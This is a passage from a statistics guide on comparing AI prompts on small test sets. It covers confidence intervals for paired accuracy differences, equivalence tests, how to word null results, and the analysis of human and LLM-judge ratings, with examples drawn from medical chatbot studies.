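| 4 | 0 | +20 points | −2 to +39 |
| 5 | 1 | +20 points | −6 to +42 |
| 8 | 4 | +20 points | −14 to +51 |

### An interval for the difference

These intervals use a method that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed. As Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, explain, it adds one to each count of flipped items and two to the total:

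F = (fixed + 1) / (N + 2)

B = (broken + 1) / (N + 2)

interval = (F − B) ± 1.96 × √((F + B − (F − B)²) / (N + 2))

In the running example, F is 6/22 = 0.273 and B is 2/22 = 0.091, so the interval is 0.182 ± 0.240, or −6 to +42 points. Its centre is 18 points because adding the two imaginary flips moves the estimate towards zero, but the team should still report the observed difference of 20 points.

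The textbook interval has the same form without the additions. For the running example it gives −2 to +42, which is not very different. But with four items fixed and none broken, it runs from +2 to +38, which excludes zero even though the exact p-value is 0.125. If no items flip, the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, as if twenty items had proved the prompts equally accurate, while the Bonett-Price interval runs from −13 to +13. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for users of that statistics package, warns that the textbook method covers the true difference less often than it should.

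An interval and a test can disagree about whether a result is significant. On twenty items, the 95% Bonett-Price interval excludes zero in exactly the cases where the mid-p value is 0.05 or less, so the two can be reported together without contradiction. The exact test is stricter: if the new prompt fixes five items and breaks none, the interval is +1 to +44 percentage points, but the exact p-value is 0.063.

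The same conflict appears in the example of 21 children from Fagerland and colleagues, whose counts are also used in *Paired contrasts*, a guide to software for such intervals. The Bonett-Price interval for the change is about 1 to 51 points, which excludes zero, but six of the eight intervals with a continuity correction include zero. A team that prefers the exact test can use an interval designed to agree with it. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* covers such intervals.

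The narrowest interval is not necessarily the best. Erdoğan and Gülhan compared methods on data from allergy tests and got the narrowest intervals from "conditional" methods, which treat the share of flipped items as known. For the running example, the exact conditional interval is −8 to +30 percentage points. It cannot go above +30 because six of the twenty items (30%) flipped, but the share could easily be higher on new items.

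### An interval for one score

Sometimes a team wants to know how precisely it has measured a single prompt. The textbook interval for one score is

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / N)

At 20 out of 20, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. At 17, 18 or 19, it extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in the results of the 20-question LangChain test, where some models' intervals went beyond the possible range and others had no width. The same happened on a 15-problem AIME exam from 2025.

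The trouble is that the textbook method estimates the noise from the observed score. A perfect score shows no variation, but a prompt with a true accuracy of 90% gets all twenty items right 12% of the time. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by checking each possible true accuracy against the noise that it would produce itself. It keeps every accuracy that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. For x correct answers out of N, the result is

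(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x × (N − x) / N + 0.96)) / (N + 3.84)

For 14 out of 20, this is (15.92 ± 4.45) / 23.84, or 48% to 85%. Other scores give:

| Correct out of 20 | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% |
| 16 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

If a prompt's true accuracy is 90%, the textbook interval contains it in 88% of twenty-item tests and the Wilson interval in 96%. At a true accuracy of 95%, those rates fall to 64% and 92%.

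Separate intervals for two scores are a poor way to compare prompts because they ignore the fact that both prompts were run on the same items. Suppose a new prompt raises the score from 12 to 18 out of 20 by fixing six items and breaking none. The Wilson intervals are 39% to 78% and 70% to 97%, which overlap, although the exact test gives p = 0.031. The team needs the interval for the difference, which is +5 to +50 percentage points.

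Charts of benchmark scores can mislead in the opposite direction because many show bars of one standard error either side of the score. Arawjo's 2026 post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but people tend to read it as nearly certain. In the running example, the bars would run from 49% to 71% for the old prompt and from 71% to 89% for the new one. They don't quite overlap, so the chart would suggest a clear win even though the p-value is 0.22.

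### Why ratios mislead on twenty items

The new prompt got a third more answers right than the old one (16 against 12) and made half as many errors (4 against 8). Both statements are true, but they sound more impressive than "four more items". The large-sample formula for ratios in the SAS guide gives a rough interval for the change in errors, from 79% fewer to 17% more.

The *odds ratio* is harder to interpret. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the odds ratio is the factor by which the new prompt multiplies those odds. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, shows that if this factor is the same for every item, the estimate for paired data is the number of fixed items divided by the number of broken ones. In the running example it is 5. An item that the old prompt gets right half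 the time has odds of 1 to 1, so the new prompt would raise them to 5 to 1, which is an 83% chance of a correct answer.

Fay calculates an interval by treating each flipped item as a toss of a possibly biased coin. Five fixes in six flips give an exact 95% interval of 0.359 to 0.996 for the probability that a flip is a fix. Converting both ends to odds gives an interval of about 0.56 to 236 for the odds ratio. The new prompt may nearly halve the odds of a correct answer or multiply them by more than 200.

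The estimated odds ratio also changes sharply with a single item. If the new prompt had broken no items, the odds ratio would be infinite, and if it had broken two, the odds ratio would be 2.5. The difference in accuracy would change by only five points in either case. When a prompt fixes 25% of questions and breaks 5%, about 36% of twenty-item sets contain no broken item and so give no usable odds ratio.

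Even on larger samples, estimated odds ratios tend to be too far from 1. In *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, Liu (2026) repeatedly drew samples of 100 people from populations with known odds ratios. A true ratio of 3.36 produced an average estimate of 3.76, and a true ratio of 9.33 produced 11.15. These data were unpaired, but the problem is similar for paired data. In *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size*, Nemes, Jonasson and colleagues (2009) found the same bias in logistic regression and warned that it can persist when several small studies are pooled.

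Standardised effect sizes have different weaknesses. *Cohen's g*, which is made for paired right-or-wrong scores, is the share of flips in the more common direction minus one half. In the running example it is 5/6 − 1/2 = 0.33, which is "large" by the usual convention of 0.25 or more. But if the new prompt has no effect and six items flip, chance alone produces a "large" g 22% of the time. With four flips, it does so 62.5% of the time. According to *Comparing Proportions/Rates using Two Paired Samples*, g is another way of writing the odds ratio so, like the odds ratio, it doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

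Stating the gain in percentage points avoids a problem with *Cohen's d*, which divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the gains on individual items. Averaging over more runs reduces that standard deviation, so d rises even when the average gain stays the same. In the earlier example of ten runs on twenty items, a 14-point gain gives a d of about 0.29 with one run and 0.57 with ten.

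### Which intervals hold up in simulations?

Researchers check a method for computing 95% intervals by simulating data with a known true value and counting how often the interval contains it. This share is the method's *coverage*, and it should be close to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

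The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. On small sets, the Wilson interval came close to its stated coverage, as did a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand.

Arawjo tested many more methods in a September 2026 paper on evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for AI evaluations. The simulations covered 15 to 100 items and included awkward cases, such as pass rates of 2% and 98% and pairs of models that almost always disagree in the same direction. For single right-or-wrong scores on 15 items, the textbook and bootstrap intervals each had a coverage of about 69%, compared with 96% for Wilson. The results for paired differences were similar:

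| Method for paired differences | Coverage, 15 items | Coverage, 100 items | Lowest coverage in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 63% | 89% | 1% |
| Bayesian (Bowyer and colleagues) | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Bonett-Price | 99% | 97% | 92% |

The bootstrap does so badly partly because, if no items flipped, every resample has a difference of zero and the interval has no width.

Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and that advice holds at twenty. For right-or-wrong scores, though, the 100-item threshold is a little high. When the simulations drew small sets from real benchmark results instead of artificial data, the bootstrap's coverage for paired differences was 83% at 15 items but reached 95% by 80.

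The paper recommends Wilson intervals for single scores and Bonett-Price intervals for paired differences, alongside the mid-p test. In the simulations with twenty items, mid-p gave false alarms 0.9% of the time and the exact test 0.3%. Across all sizes, mid-p detected 33% of the simulated improvements and the exact test 28%. The Wilcoxon test, which ranks differences by size, detected slightly more than mid-p, but its results conflicted with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often, so Arawjo kept mid-p.

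With fewer than 15 items, evalstats gives no statistics. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely informed by the simulations, so exceeding it with twenty items does not mean that a set has passed a natural threshold.

### Bayesian interval or Bonett-Price?

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons, while Arawjo recommends Bonett-Price. The Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, which is how plausible each possibility is before seeing the data. Under this prior, every accuracy is equally likely for each prompt, and the two prompts will probably succeed on many of the same questions. The software draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, then weights each by how well it predicts the observed results. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy.

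Bowyer and colleagues judge methods by their average coverage over many possible accuracies, so a method can do well even if its coverage is poor at some of them. Arawjo gives more weight to the worst case and prefers intervals that are slightly too wide.

Bowyer and colleagues also generated their main simulated data from the same prior that their Bayesian method assumes, which gives the method an advantage. It generally still did at least as well as the textbook interval when they repeated the simulations with other distributions of accuracy. But they compared it with the textbook and bootstrap intervals, not with Bonett-Price, so their results give no reason to prefer it to Bonett-Price.

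Arawjo compared the Bayesian and Bonett-Price intervals, and the differences are small. The lowest coverage was 89.0% for the Bayesian interval and 91.7% for Bonett-Price, each estimated from 300 simulated sets with a standard error of nearly two points. The Bayesian interval wrongly excluded zero more often (2.3% of the time against 1.2%), though both rates are well under 5%, but it also detected slightly more of the real differences (24% against 20%).

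For twenty unrelated questions marked right or wrong, Bonett-Price is easier to use because it needs only a pocket calculator. The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage where no simple formula works. Bowyer and colleagues simulated single scores on grouped questions, such as several about the same passage, and found that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size.

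### The probability that the new prompt is better

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that the new prompt is better, which a p-value cannot. Suppose that, before the test, the team considers every possible share of fixes among the flipped items equally likely. After five fixes and one break, the probability that fixes are truly more common than breaks equals the probability of at most five heads in seven tosses of a fair coin, which is 120/128, or 94%.

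The team can also calculate the probability that the gain is large enough to be useful. For example, the new prompt may cost more to run, so that only a gain of more than 10 points would justify it. The probability of a gain that large is about 73% if the team treats all combinations of the four outcomes (both right, both wrong, fixed and broken) as equally likely before seeing the results.

A 94% probability of improvement sounds much more convincing than p = 0.22, but both come from the same six flips. When the new prompt is ahead, this prior always gives a probability of one minus half the mid-p value, which here is 1 − 0.125/2 = 0.9375. Converting a measure of how surprising the result is into a probability of improvement depends entirely on the prior.

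The answer depends on the prior. A team whose past changes tended to break about as many items as they fixed might start as if it had already seen nine fixes and nine breaks. With that prior, the probability that the new prompt is better falls to 79%.

The first prior also rules out a change with exactly no effect. Suppose instead that half of the team's changes do nothing, and that for the other half every share of fixes is equally likely. A split of five to one among six flips has a probability of 9.4% if the change does nothing and 14.3% if it does something, so the result raises the probability of a real effect only from 50% to 60%. Multiplying this by the 94% chance that a real effect is an improvement gives a 57% probability that the change is an improvement. A team that reports such a probability should state its prior next to it, because the same results give 94% under the first prior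 and 57% under the second.

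## What does a null result on twenty items show?

A null result on twenty items usually shows very little, because a team should expect one whether the new prompt does nothing or raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. A team that wants to claim two prompts perform equally well needs a different test, and it will almost never pass that test with only twenty items.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against reading "not significant" as "no effect". They considered this mistake a far greater problem than significant results that are too small to matter.

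With the exact test on twenty items, a real 20-point gain produces a null result about four times in five. A useless prompt produces a null result more than 99% of the time if a fifth of the items flip, so a null result barely helps to tell the two apart. If a team starts out thinking that a 20-point gain and no gain are equally likely, a null result raises the probability of no gain from 50% to only 55%. It is better evidence against a huge effect, since the same calculation with a 50-point gain raises the probability of no gain to 87%.

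Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can affect policy. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a laboratory study of whether fighting off viruses harms wild salmon. The study rejected all three of its hypotheses about such harm because the results were not significant. Its conclusions bear on a dispute over whether one of the viruses threatens wild populations.

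### How to test for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference, so a small, noisy comparison tends to leave that assumption standing. An equivalence test assumes that the prompts differ by an amount that matters, and the team needs enough data to reject that. It has four steps:

1. Before running anything, choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would still make no practical difference. Here it is 10 points.
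2. Test whether the results rule out a loss of 10 points or more, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.
3. Test whether they rule out a gain of 10 points or more in the same way.
4. Conclude that the prompts are equivalent only if both tests are significant.

Statisticians call this procedure TOST, for "two one-sided tests". A quicker way is to calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% because each end corresponds to one of the tests and leaves out 5%. Running two tests does not double the error rate, because both have to succeed. If the new prompt is really 10 points better, the test for a gain of that size will wrongly rule it out at most about 5% of the time, whatever the result of the other test.

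In the running example, the 90% Bonett-Price interval is −2 to +38 points. The results rule out a loss of 10 points but not a gain of 10, so they do not show equivalence.

If the new prompt is much cheaper, the team may be happy to adopt it as long as it is less than 10 points worse. The team then needs only the test for a loss, called a *non-inferiority test*, and the running example passes it.

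In either case, the team has to fix the margin in advance, because any result looks equivalent if the margin is wide enough. In the running example, a margin of 39 points would be wide enough.

### When both prompts get the same score

Suppose the two prompts get exactly the same score on twenty items. The p-value is 1, which can look like proof that they are equally good. The intervals show otherwise:

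| Fixed | Broken | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±11 points | ±13 points |
| 1 | 1 | ±15 points | ±18 points |
| 2 | 2 | ±18 points | ±22 points |
| 3 | 3 | ±21 points | ±25 points |

No result on twenty items can show that two prompts score within 10 points of each other, because the 90% interval for the difference extends past 10 points even when the prompts agree on every item. For example, a new prompt that fixes 10% of questions and breaks none is 10 points better, but it would match the old prompt on every item in 12% of twenty-item sets.

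Complete agreement is also unlikely, because items flip from one run to the next. If each item has a 20% chance of flipping, two equally good prompts will agree on all twenty only about 1% of the time. The approximate number of items needed for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, when the prompts really are equally good, is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × share flipped / margin²

With 20% of items flipping, this gives about 171 items for a margin of 10 points and 685 for a margin of 5.

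If no items flip, the team should check that the new prompt reached the model. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, adding soundtrack transcripts to the prompt appeared to change none of the results on 400 video clips. Nobody had made transcripts for those clips, and the software gave no warning that it had added nothing. With real transcripts, accuracy fell by 10 points on one set of 200 clips and by 13 on the other.

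### When no items break

Before a release, a team often wants to know whether a new prompt breaks anything that used to work. Suppose it breaks none of the twenty items. If its true breakage rate is b, the probability of this result is (1 − b)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

This is a one-sided 95% bound. The prompt could break about one question in seven and still have a 5% chance of passing all twenty items. The *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. If an event never happens in n cases, its rate could be as high as 3/n, which is 15% for twenty items. One broken item raises the exact bound to about 22%.

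The bound is higher for customers whose questions the old prompt answers correctly, because only those answers can break. If the old prompt passed 15 of the twenty items and the new one passes the same 15, the bound for these customers is 18%.

To get the bound below 5%, a team needs 59 items that the old prompt passes, and the new prompt must pass them all. Getting it below 1% takes 299 such items. Items that the old prompt passes cannot show an improvement, but they are the ones needed to test for regressions. They are also often easier to collect, since a team can take them from conversations that went well.

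### Why calculating power afterwards does not help

After a null result, someone may use the observed gain to calculate whether the test had enough power. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) calls using such calculations to interpret a null result "fundamentally flawed".

Power calculated from the observed gain adds little information beyond the p-value. It is about 50% when the gain is exactly at the threshold for significance, and lower when the gain is smaller.

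*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* lists both figures for its comparisons, including these five on 200 questions each:

| p-value | Power at the observed gain |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | 5% |
| 0.607 | 12% |
| 0.324 | 21% |
| 0.180 | 36% |
| 0.066 | 51% |

The match is not perfect because the p-values come from the exact test and the power comes from a normal approximation. The paper reports the power column only for completeness and does not rely on it.

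Calculated power is therefore about 50% or less for nearly every null result. A low value doesn't show that the test was underpowered, since the same calculation would also give low power after a null result on a million items. Higher calculated power doesn't support "no effect" either, since the comparison with the highest power in the table is the one that came closest to showing a difference.

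Some statisticians defend power calculations made after a study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that such calculations are not automatically invalid and that researchers trust calculations made beforehand too much. But an earlier post on the same blog, *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), concedes that calculating the power of a single test from its own observed effect is often uninformative.

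The usefulness of a power calculation depends on where its effect size comes from. The University of Texas' *COMMON MISTEAKS* points out that using the observed effect ignores which effects would be important in practice. If only a 10-point gain would justify the new prompt's cost, the team can calculate the power to detect 10 points at any time. On twenty items, that power is about 3% with the exact test if the prompt breaks 5% of questions, so the comparison had almost no chance of detecting the gain the team cared about.

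### The smallest effect the test could have detected

If the team has no particular gain in mind, it can report the minimum detectable effect, which is about 46 points for the exact test on twenty items. Unlike power at the observed gain, this figure describes the design. Readers can compare it with whatever gain matters to them.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) report their null results alongside the effect sizes their experiments could detect. Their software checks the data that an AI agent gets back from its tools and, if something looks wrong, adds a warning that lists other tools to try. To find out which parts of the warning helped, they compared versions of it on 57 tasks with two models, or 114 pairs. In one comparison, agents completed 43 of the 114 when the warning was a general caution and 40 when it named the exact fault. The detectable effects for these control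 experiments were 17 to 19 points, and they write that the null results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence".

A confidence interval can show more than the detectable effect does. In one control experiment, the tools worked normally, so any warnings were false alarms. The agents completed 74 of the 114 tasks with the software on and 74 with it off, and the 95% interval for the difference was ±5.3 points. That implies a detectable effect of about 7.5 points, less than half the 17 that Panthi and Abdelfattah report from simulations. The 90% interval would be about ±4.4 points, so the experiment would have shown equivalence within 5 points if they had set that margin in advance.

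However, equivalence would apply only to the average. The warnings made five runs succeed and five others fail, and the paper points out that they are not harmless.

A minimum detectable effect is less useful when researchers compare it with the observed effect. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much more often 25 AI judges changed their verdicts when their instructions were paraphrased than when the wording stayed the same. In 36 of the 87 judge and task combinations with results stable enough to interpret, the estimated effect was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. The paper calls these results "uninformative rather than null".

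This rule restates the p-value. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, so any estimate below it has a p-value above about 0.005. The paper reports 68 of the 87 results as significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but only 51 are above their minimum detectable effects, so at least 17 are both significant and "uninformative".

The rule also dismisses some informative null results. When the judge qwen-3.6-flash had to choose the more relevant of two passages, rewording changed its agreement by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +1.8. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider effects below 2 points too small to matter in practice, so this interval rules out every effect they would care about. Under their rule, the result still counts as uninformative.

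They are right to be wary of small estimates from noisy data. An earlier version of their study tested three judges from one company and reported that rewording had no meaningful effect on fact-checking. With 24 judges, agreement on that task fell by an average of 5.7 points, well above their threshold.

### Null results that rule something out

On larger sets, a null result can be a real finding. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* shows the difference between testing on 200 questions and on 900. On 200, switching from evenly spaced video frames to another selection method fixed 18 answers and broke 17. The p-value was 1.000, but the 95% interval was −5.5 to +6.5 points, too wide to rule out even the largest of the 1-to-5-point gains typically reported in this field.

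On 900 questions, the paper's own selection method scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames, with a 90% interval of −1.2 to +3.7. The two methods were therefore equivalent within the paper's margin of 5 points, which it had set at the top of the range of claimed gains. They were not equivalent within 3 points, and no other selection method in the full comparison met that margin. The paper concludes that a gain of 5 points is ruled out but a gain of a few points is still possible.

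Larson and Leach had enough documents to rule out much smaller effects. They compared two prompts for sorting scanned documents, one with dictionary-style definitions of the categories and one with only the names. On 38,377 documents, the definitions raised accuracy by 0.16 points for one model and 0.17 for another. Neither difference was significant, and the 95% intervals excluded any gain above 0.45 points, so they call this "a tightly bounded null result". Although average accuracy barely changed, the first model gave different answers under the two prompts for 2,354 documents, about 6% of the total.

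They tested the same prompts on a second collection of 1,001 documents, fifty times as many items as in a twenty-item test. They were more cautious about the null results from this collection, calling them weak evidence of no effect.

In other cases, the data do not settle the question. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, tested whether rewriting an AI system's stored notes more explicitly helps different models interpret them the same way. On 172 notes, agreement on facts rose by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 0.033. They write that the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and estimate that telling the two apart would take 10 to 15 times as many notes.

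### How to word a null result

A null result on twenty items never justifies the conclusion that the new prompt had no effect. Reporting that "there was no significant difference" encourages readers to draw that conclusion anyway. Better wording depends on which effect sizes the confidence interval excludes.

If the interval includes both no effect and effects large enough to matter, the result is inconclusive. For the running example, the team could write:

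> "The new prompt scored 20 points higher, fixing five items and breaking one (95% interval −6 to +42, exact p = 0.22). This result does not settle whether the new prompt helps. With twenty items, we could reliably detect only gains of about 46 points or more."

Sometimes the interval excludes large effects but includes smaller ones that would still matter. If the new prompt fixes one item and breaks one, the team could write:

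> "Both prompts got the same score, with one item fixed and one broken (95% interval −18 to +18 points). A difference of 20 points or more is unlikely, but we cannot rule out a difference of 10 points, which would matter to us."

The team can describe the prompts as equivalent only if it set a margin in advance and the whole 90% interval lies inside it. That takes a larger set. If the new prompt fixes five of 400 items and breaks one, the team could write:

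> "Before the test, we decided that a difference of less than 3 points would not matter. The new prompt scored 1 point higher on 400 items (90% interval −0.2 to +2.1), so the two prompts are equivalent in accuracy within that margin."

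## How should chatbot studies with ratings be analysed and reported?

Comparing two prompts on twenty items gives twenty observations, however many people rate the answers. The analysis should reduce each item to one difference between the prompts and test those twenty differences. A language model's ratings are not safe to test directly, even if they agree closely with human ratings, so people should rate every answer in a set this small.

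### Testing twenty differences

Suppose someone rates the support chatbot's answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which prompt produced them. The new prompt's average is 0.4 points higher, and the ratings of the twenty items changed as follows:

| Change in rating | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Items** | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.88, so the standard error is 0.88/√20 ≈ 0.197, and

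t = 0.40 / 0.197 ≈ 2.03

With twenty items, t has to reach 2.09 to be significant at the 0.05 level. This threshold is higher than the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only twenty differences. The p-value here is 0.057, and the 95% interval is 0.40 ± 2.09 × 0.197, or −0.01 to +0.81 points.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses the order of the differences instead of their exact sizes. It drops the eight items whose rating did not change and ranks the other twelve from the smallest change to the largest. The ten one-point changes share ranks 1 to 10, so each gets the average, 5.5. The two two-point gains share ranks 11 and 12, so each gets 11.5. The ranks of the three losses add up to 16.5, and those of the nine gains to 61.5.

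If the new prompt made no difference, each rank would be equally likely to belong to a gain or a loss. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to assign the 12 ranks to gains and losses. In 178 of these the ranks of the losses add up to 16.5 or less, and in another 178 the ranks of the gains do, so p = 356/4,096 ≈ 0.087.

Ties reduce what the Wilcoxon test can detect. The test drops items whose two ratings are equal, which leaves twelve of the twenty items here. With fewer than six changed ratings, the exact test can never be significant, and the same is true of the exact McNemar test. If every change is a single point, all the ranks are equal and the Wilcoxon test becomes the exact McNemar test. Many programs switch to a bell-curve approximation when they find ties. In this example the approximation gives a p-value of 0.059 instead of 0.087, so the team should report which version it used.

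The t-test treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and one extreme change can dominate its result. The Wilcoxon test limits the influence of extreme changes, and Arawjo recommends it for rating-scale p-values on sets of 15 to 100 items. Either test is reasonable if the team chooses it in advance. The report should give the average difference and its interval whichever test is used.

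With twenty items, the t-test has 80% power only if the true average difference is at least 0.66 standard deviations of the paired differences. In the example, that is about 0.58 points on the five-point scale. Power falls to 56% if the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, and to 25% if it is 0.3.

An average can also hide a dangerous answer. If nineteen answers improve by one point and the twentieth now recommends a harmful dose, both tests will give strong evidence for the new prompt. One remedy is to count unsafe answers separately. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, for example, classifies each answer to parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency as safe or unsafe, then examines what the unsafe ones have in common.

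### Three raters do not make sixty observations

If three people rate both answers to each of twenty questions, the study has 60 rating differences. But all three rate the same pairs of answers, so an unusually good answer from the new prompt will tend to get high ratings from all of them.

Suppose the correlation between any two raters' differences on the same item is 0.6. The design effect for questions that share a document also applies here and equals 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the 60 differences carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. If the new prompt has no average effect, a t-test that treats all 60 as independent will still give a significant result about 18% of the time.

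The simplest correct analysis averages the three ratings of each answer and runs the test on the twenty differences, one per item. Averaging removes some of the raters' individual noise, which in this example lowers the detectable difference from 0.66 of a single rater's standard deviation with one rater to 0.57 with three. An unlimited number of raters would lower it only to 0.51, because more raters, like more runs, cannot make up for having few items.

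A mixed model with terms for items and raters can use all 60 differences at once, but it has to let the prompt's effect vary from item to item. A model that accounts only for some items being harder than others has nearly the same flaw as pooling.

Averaging ratings does not remove a preference that the raters share. If all three raters are specialists who like thorough answers, their average may be a poor measure of what patients would find useful.

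### Prompt comparisons in medicine

Small question sets are common in research on medical chatbots. The vitamin D study used 44 questions, and two other studies from 2026 that it discusses used 22 and 15. Some studies in this field compare prompts, and their results show how easy it is to read too much into a p-value.

*Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management* tested a corrective prompt on two chatbots, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5. Raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, practicality, readability and safety. The reported gains are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 questions. Nine of the ten gains were significant and would remain so after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt's effect was large enough to detect with 21 questions. For example, DeepSeek's safety rating rose from 3.33 to 4.24.

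The exception was GPT-4o's safety rating, which rose by 0.19 points (p = 0.227). These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.12 to +0.50. The prompt may therefore have improved GPT-4o's safety more than its readability, which rose by a statistically significant 0.38 points.

To find out whether the prompt helped DeepSeek more than GPT-4o, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call an *interaction*. A significant gain for DeepSeek and a non-significant one for GPT-4o would not be enough to show this. The back pain study tested the interaction and found a clear difference for safety (p = 0.002).

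The same test would have been useful in *Evaluating the efficacy of large language models in cardio-oncology patient education*, which examined how a prompt changed three chatbots' answers about heart problems in cancer patients. The share of ratings that counted as accurate fell for all three:

| Chatbot | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 51.2% | 0.15 |
| Kimi | 70.0% | 48.8% | below 0.01 |
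| DouBao | 57.5% | 7.5% | below 0.01 |

Kimi's decline was only 10 points larger than GPT-4's, and a test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.36, even if every rating counts as an independent observation. This is too little evidence to conclude that GPT-4 withstood the prompt and Kimi did not.

Counting them that way is itself doubtful. The percentages are multiples of 1/80, and an unpaired test on 80 ratings before and 80 after reproduces the p-value of 0.15. If, say, four people each scored the same twenty answers, and the correlation between raters was 0.5, Kimi's p-value would rise from 0.006 to about 0.08. Matching the answers by question could lower it again. DouBao's sharp drop would be significant under any sensible analysis.

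The prompt made GPT-4's answers easier to read and cut their average length from 312 words to 170. But ratings of comprehensiveness, helpfulness and practicality fell significantly for all three chatbots. If the study had measured only readability, the prompt would have looked like an improvement.

A study can also treat repeated runs, rather than questions, as its sample. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* gave medical examinations to several models five times with a special prompt and five times without it. On the midterm, GPT-3.5's average rose from 59.2 to 69.8 (p < 0.001), while GPT-4o's rose from 88.6 to 89.6 (p = 0.07). The second p-value matches a t-test on the five total scores from each condition, so it applies to reruns of this examination, not to performance on other questions. The same scores give a 95% interval of about −0.1 to +2.1 points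 for GPT-4o's gain, so a large benefit on this examination is unlikely.

Two of these papers also contain conflicting figures. The examination study's table gives GPT-4o's averages as 88.6 and 89.6, but its text gives 91.3% and 91.6%. The back pain study reports a standardised effect of 0.62 for GPT-4o's accuracy, with a 95% interval of −0.69 to +0.69. That interval is centred on zero, so it cannot belong to the estimate, and it contradicts the p-value below 0.001 in the same row. Anyone with the individual scores could correct such errors quickly.

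### When a language model gives the ratings

Researchers often have a language model rate the answers, check its scores against a sample of human ratings, and then run an ordinary significance test on the model's scores. Arawjo simulated this procedure with many kinds of biased model raters and found that high agreement with the human ratings did not prevent false positives.

Common measures of agreement run from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). On rating scales, the false-alarm rate was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", and it returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with agreement of 0.81 could still produce false alarms about 37% of the time.

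Suppose, for example, that people would give both prompts the same rating on all twenty items. A model judge matches the human rating on 33 of the 40 answers but rates the other seven, all from the new prompt, one point too high because they are long. The new prompt now scores higher on seven items and lower on none, so the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.016 for a difference that does not exist.

Agreement measures how close a judge's scores are to people's across all the answers, while a comparison of prompts depends on whether the judge's errors favour one prompt. If an accurate judge slightly favours one prompt, the test can detect a difference that isn't real. A judge with the same bias and more random error would agree with people less often, but the test would also detect the false difference less often.

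Arawjo found a false difference of this kind in real data, 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six language models rated the essays, and their average score had an agreement of 0.66 with human raters on a sample, which counts as "substantial". The models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but scores from trained people, who had rated every essay, showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

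A judge's instructions can also shift its verdicts. In Yorke's experiment, dropping the judge's written reasoning and some of its other instructions raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun from 21.2% to 5.6%. The verdicts became more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. A report should therefore include the judge's exact version and full instructions.

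### Correcting the judge with human ratings

If people rate a random sample of the items, a team can use their ratings to estimate the judge's error and remove it. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form,

corrected gain = judge's gain on all items + (people's gain − judge's gain on the sampled items)

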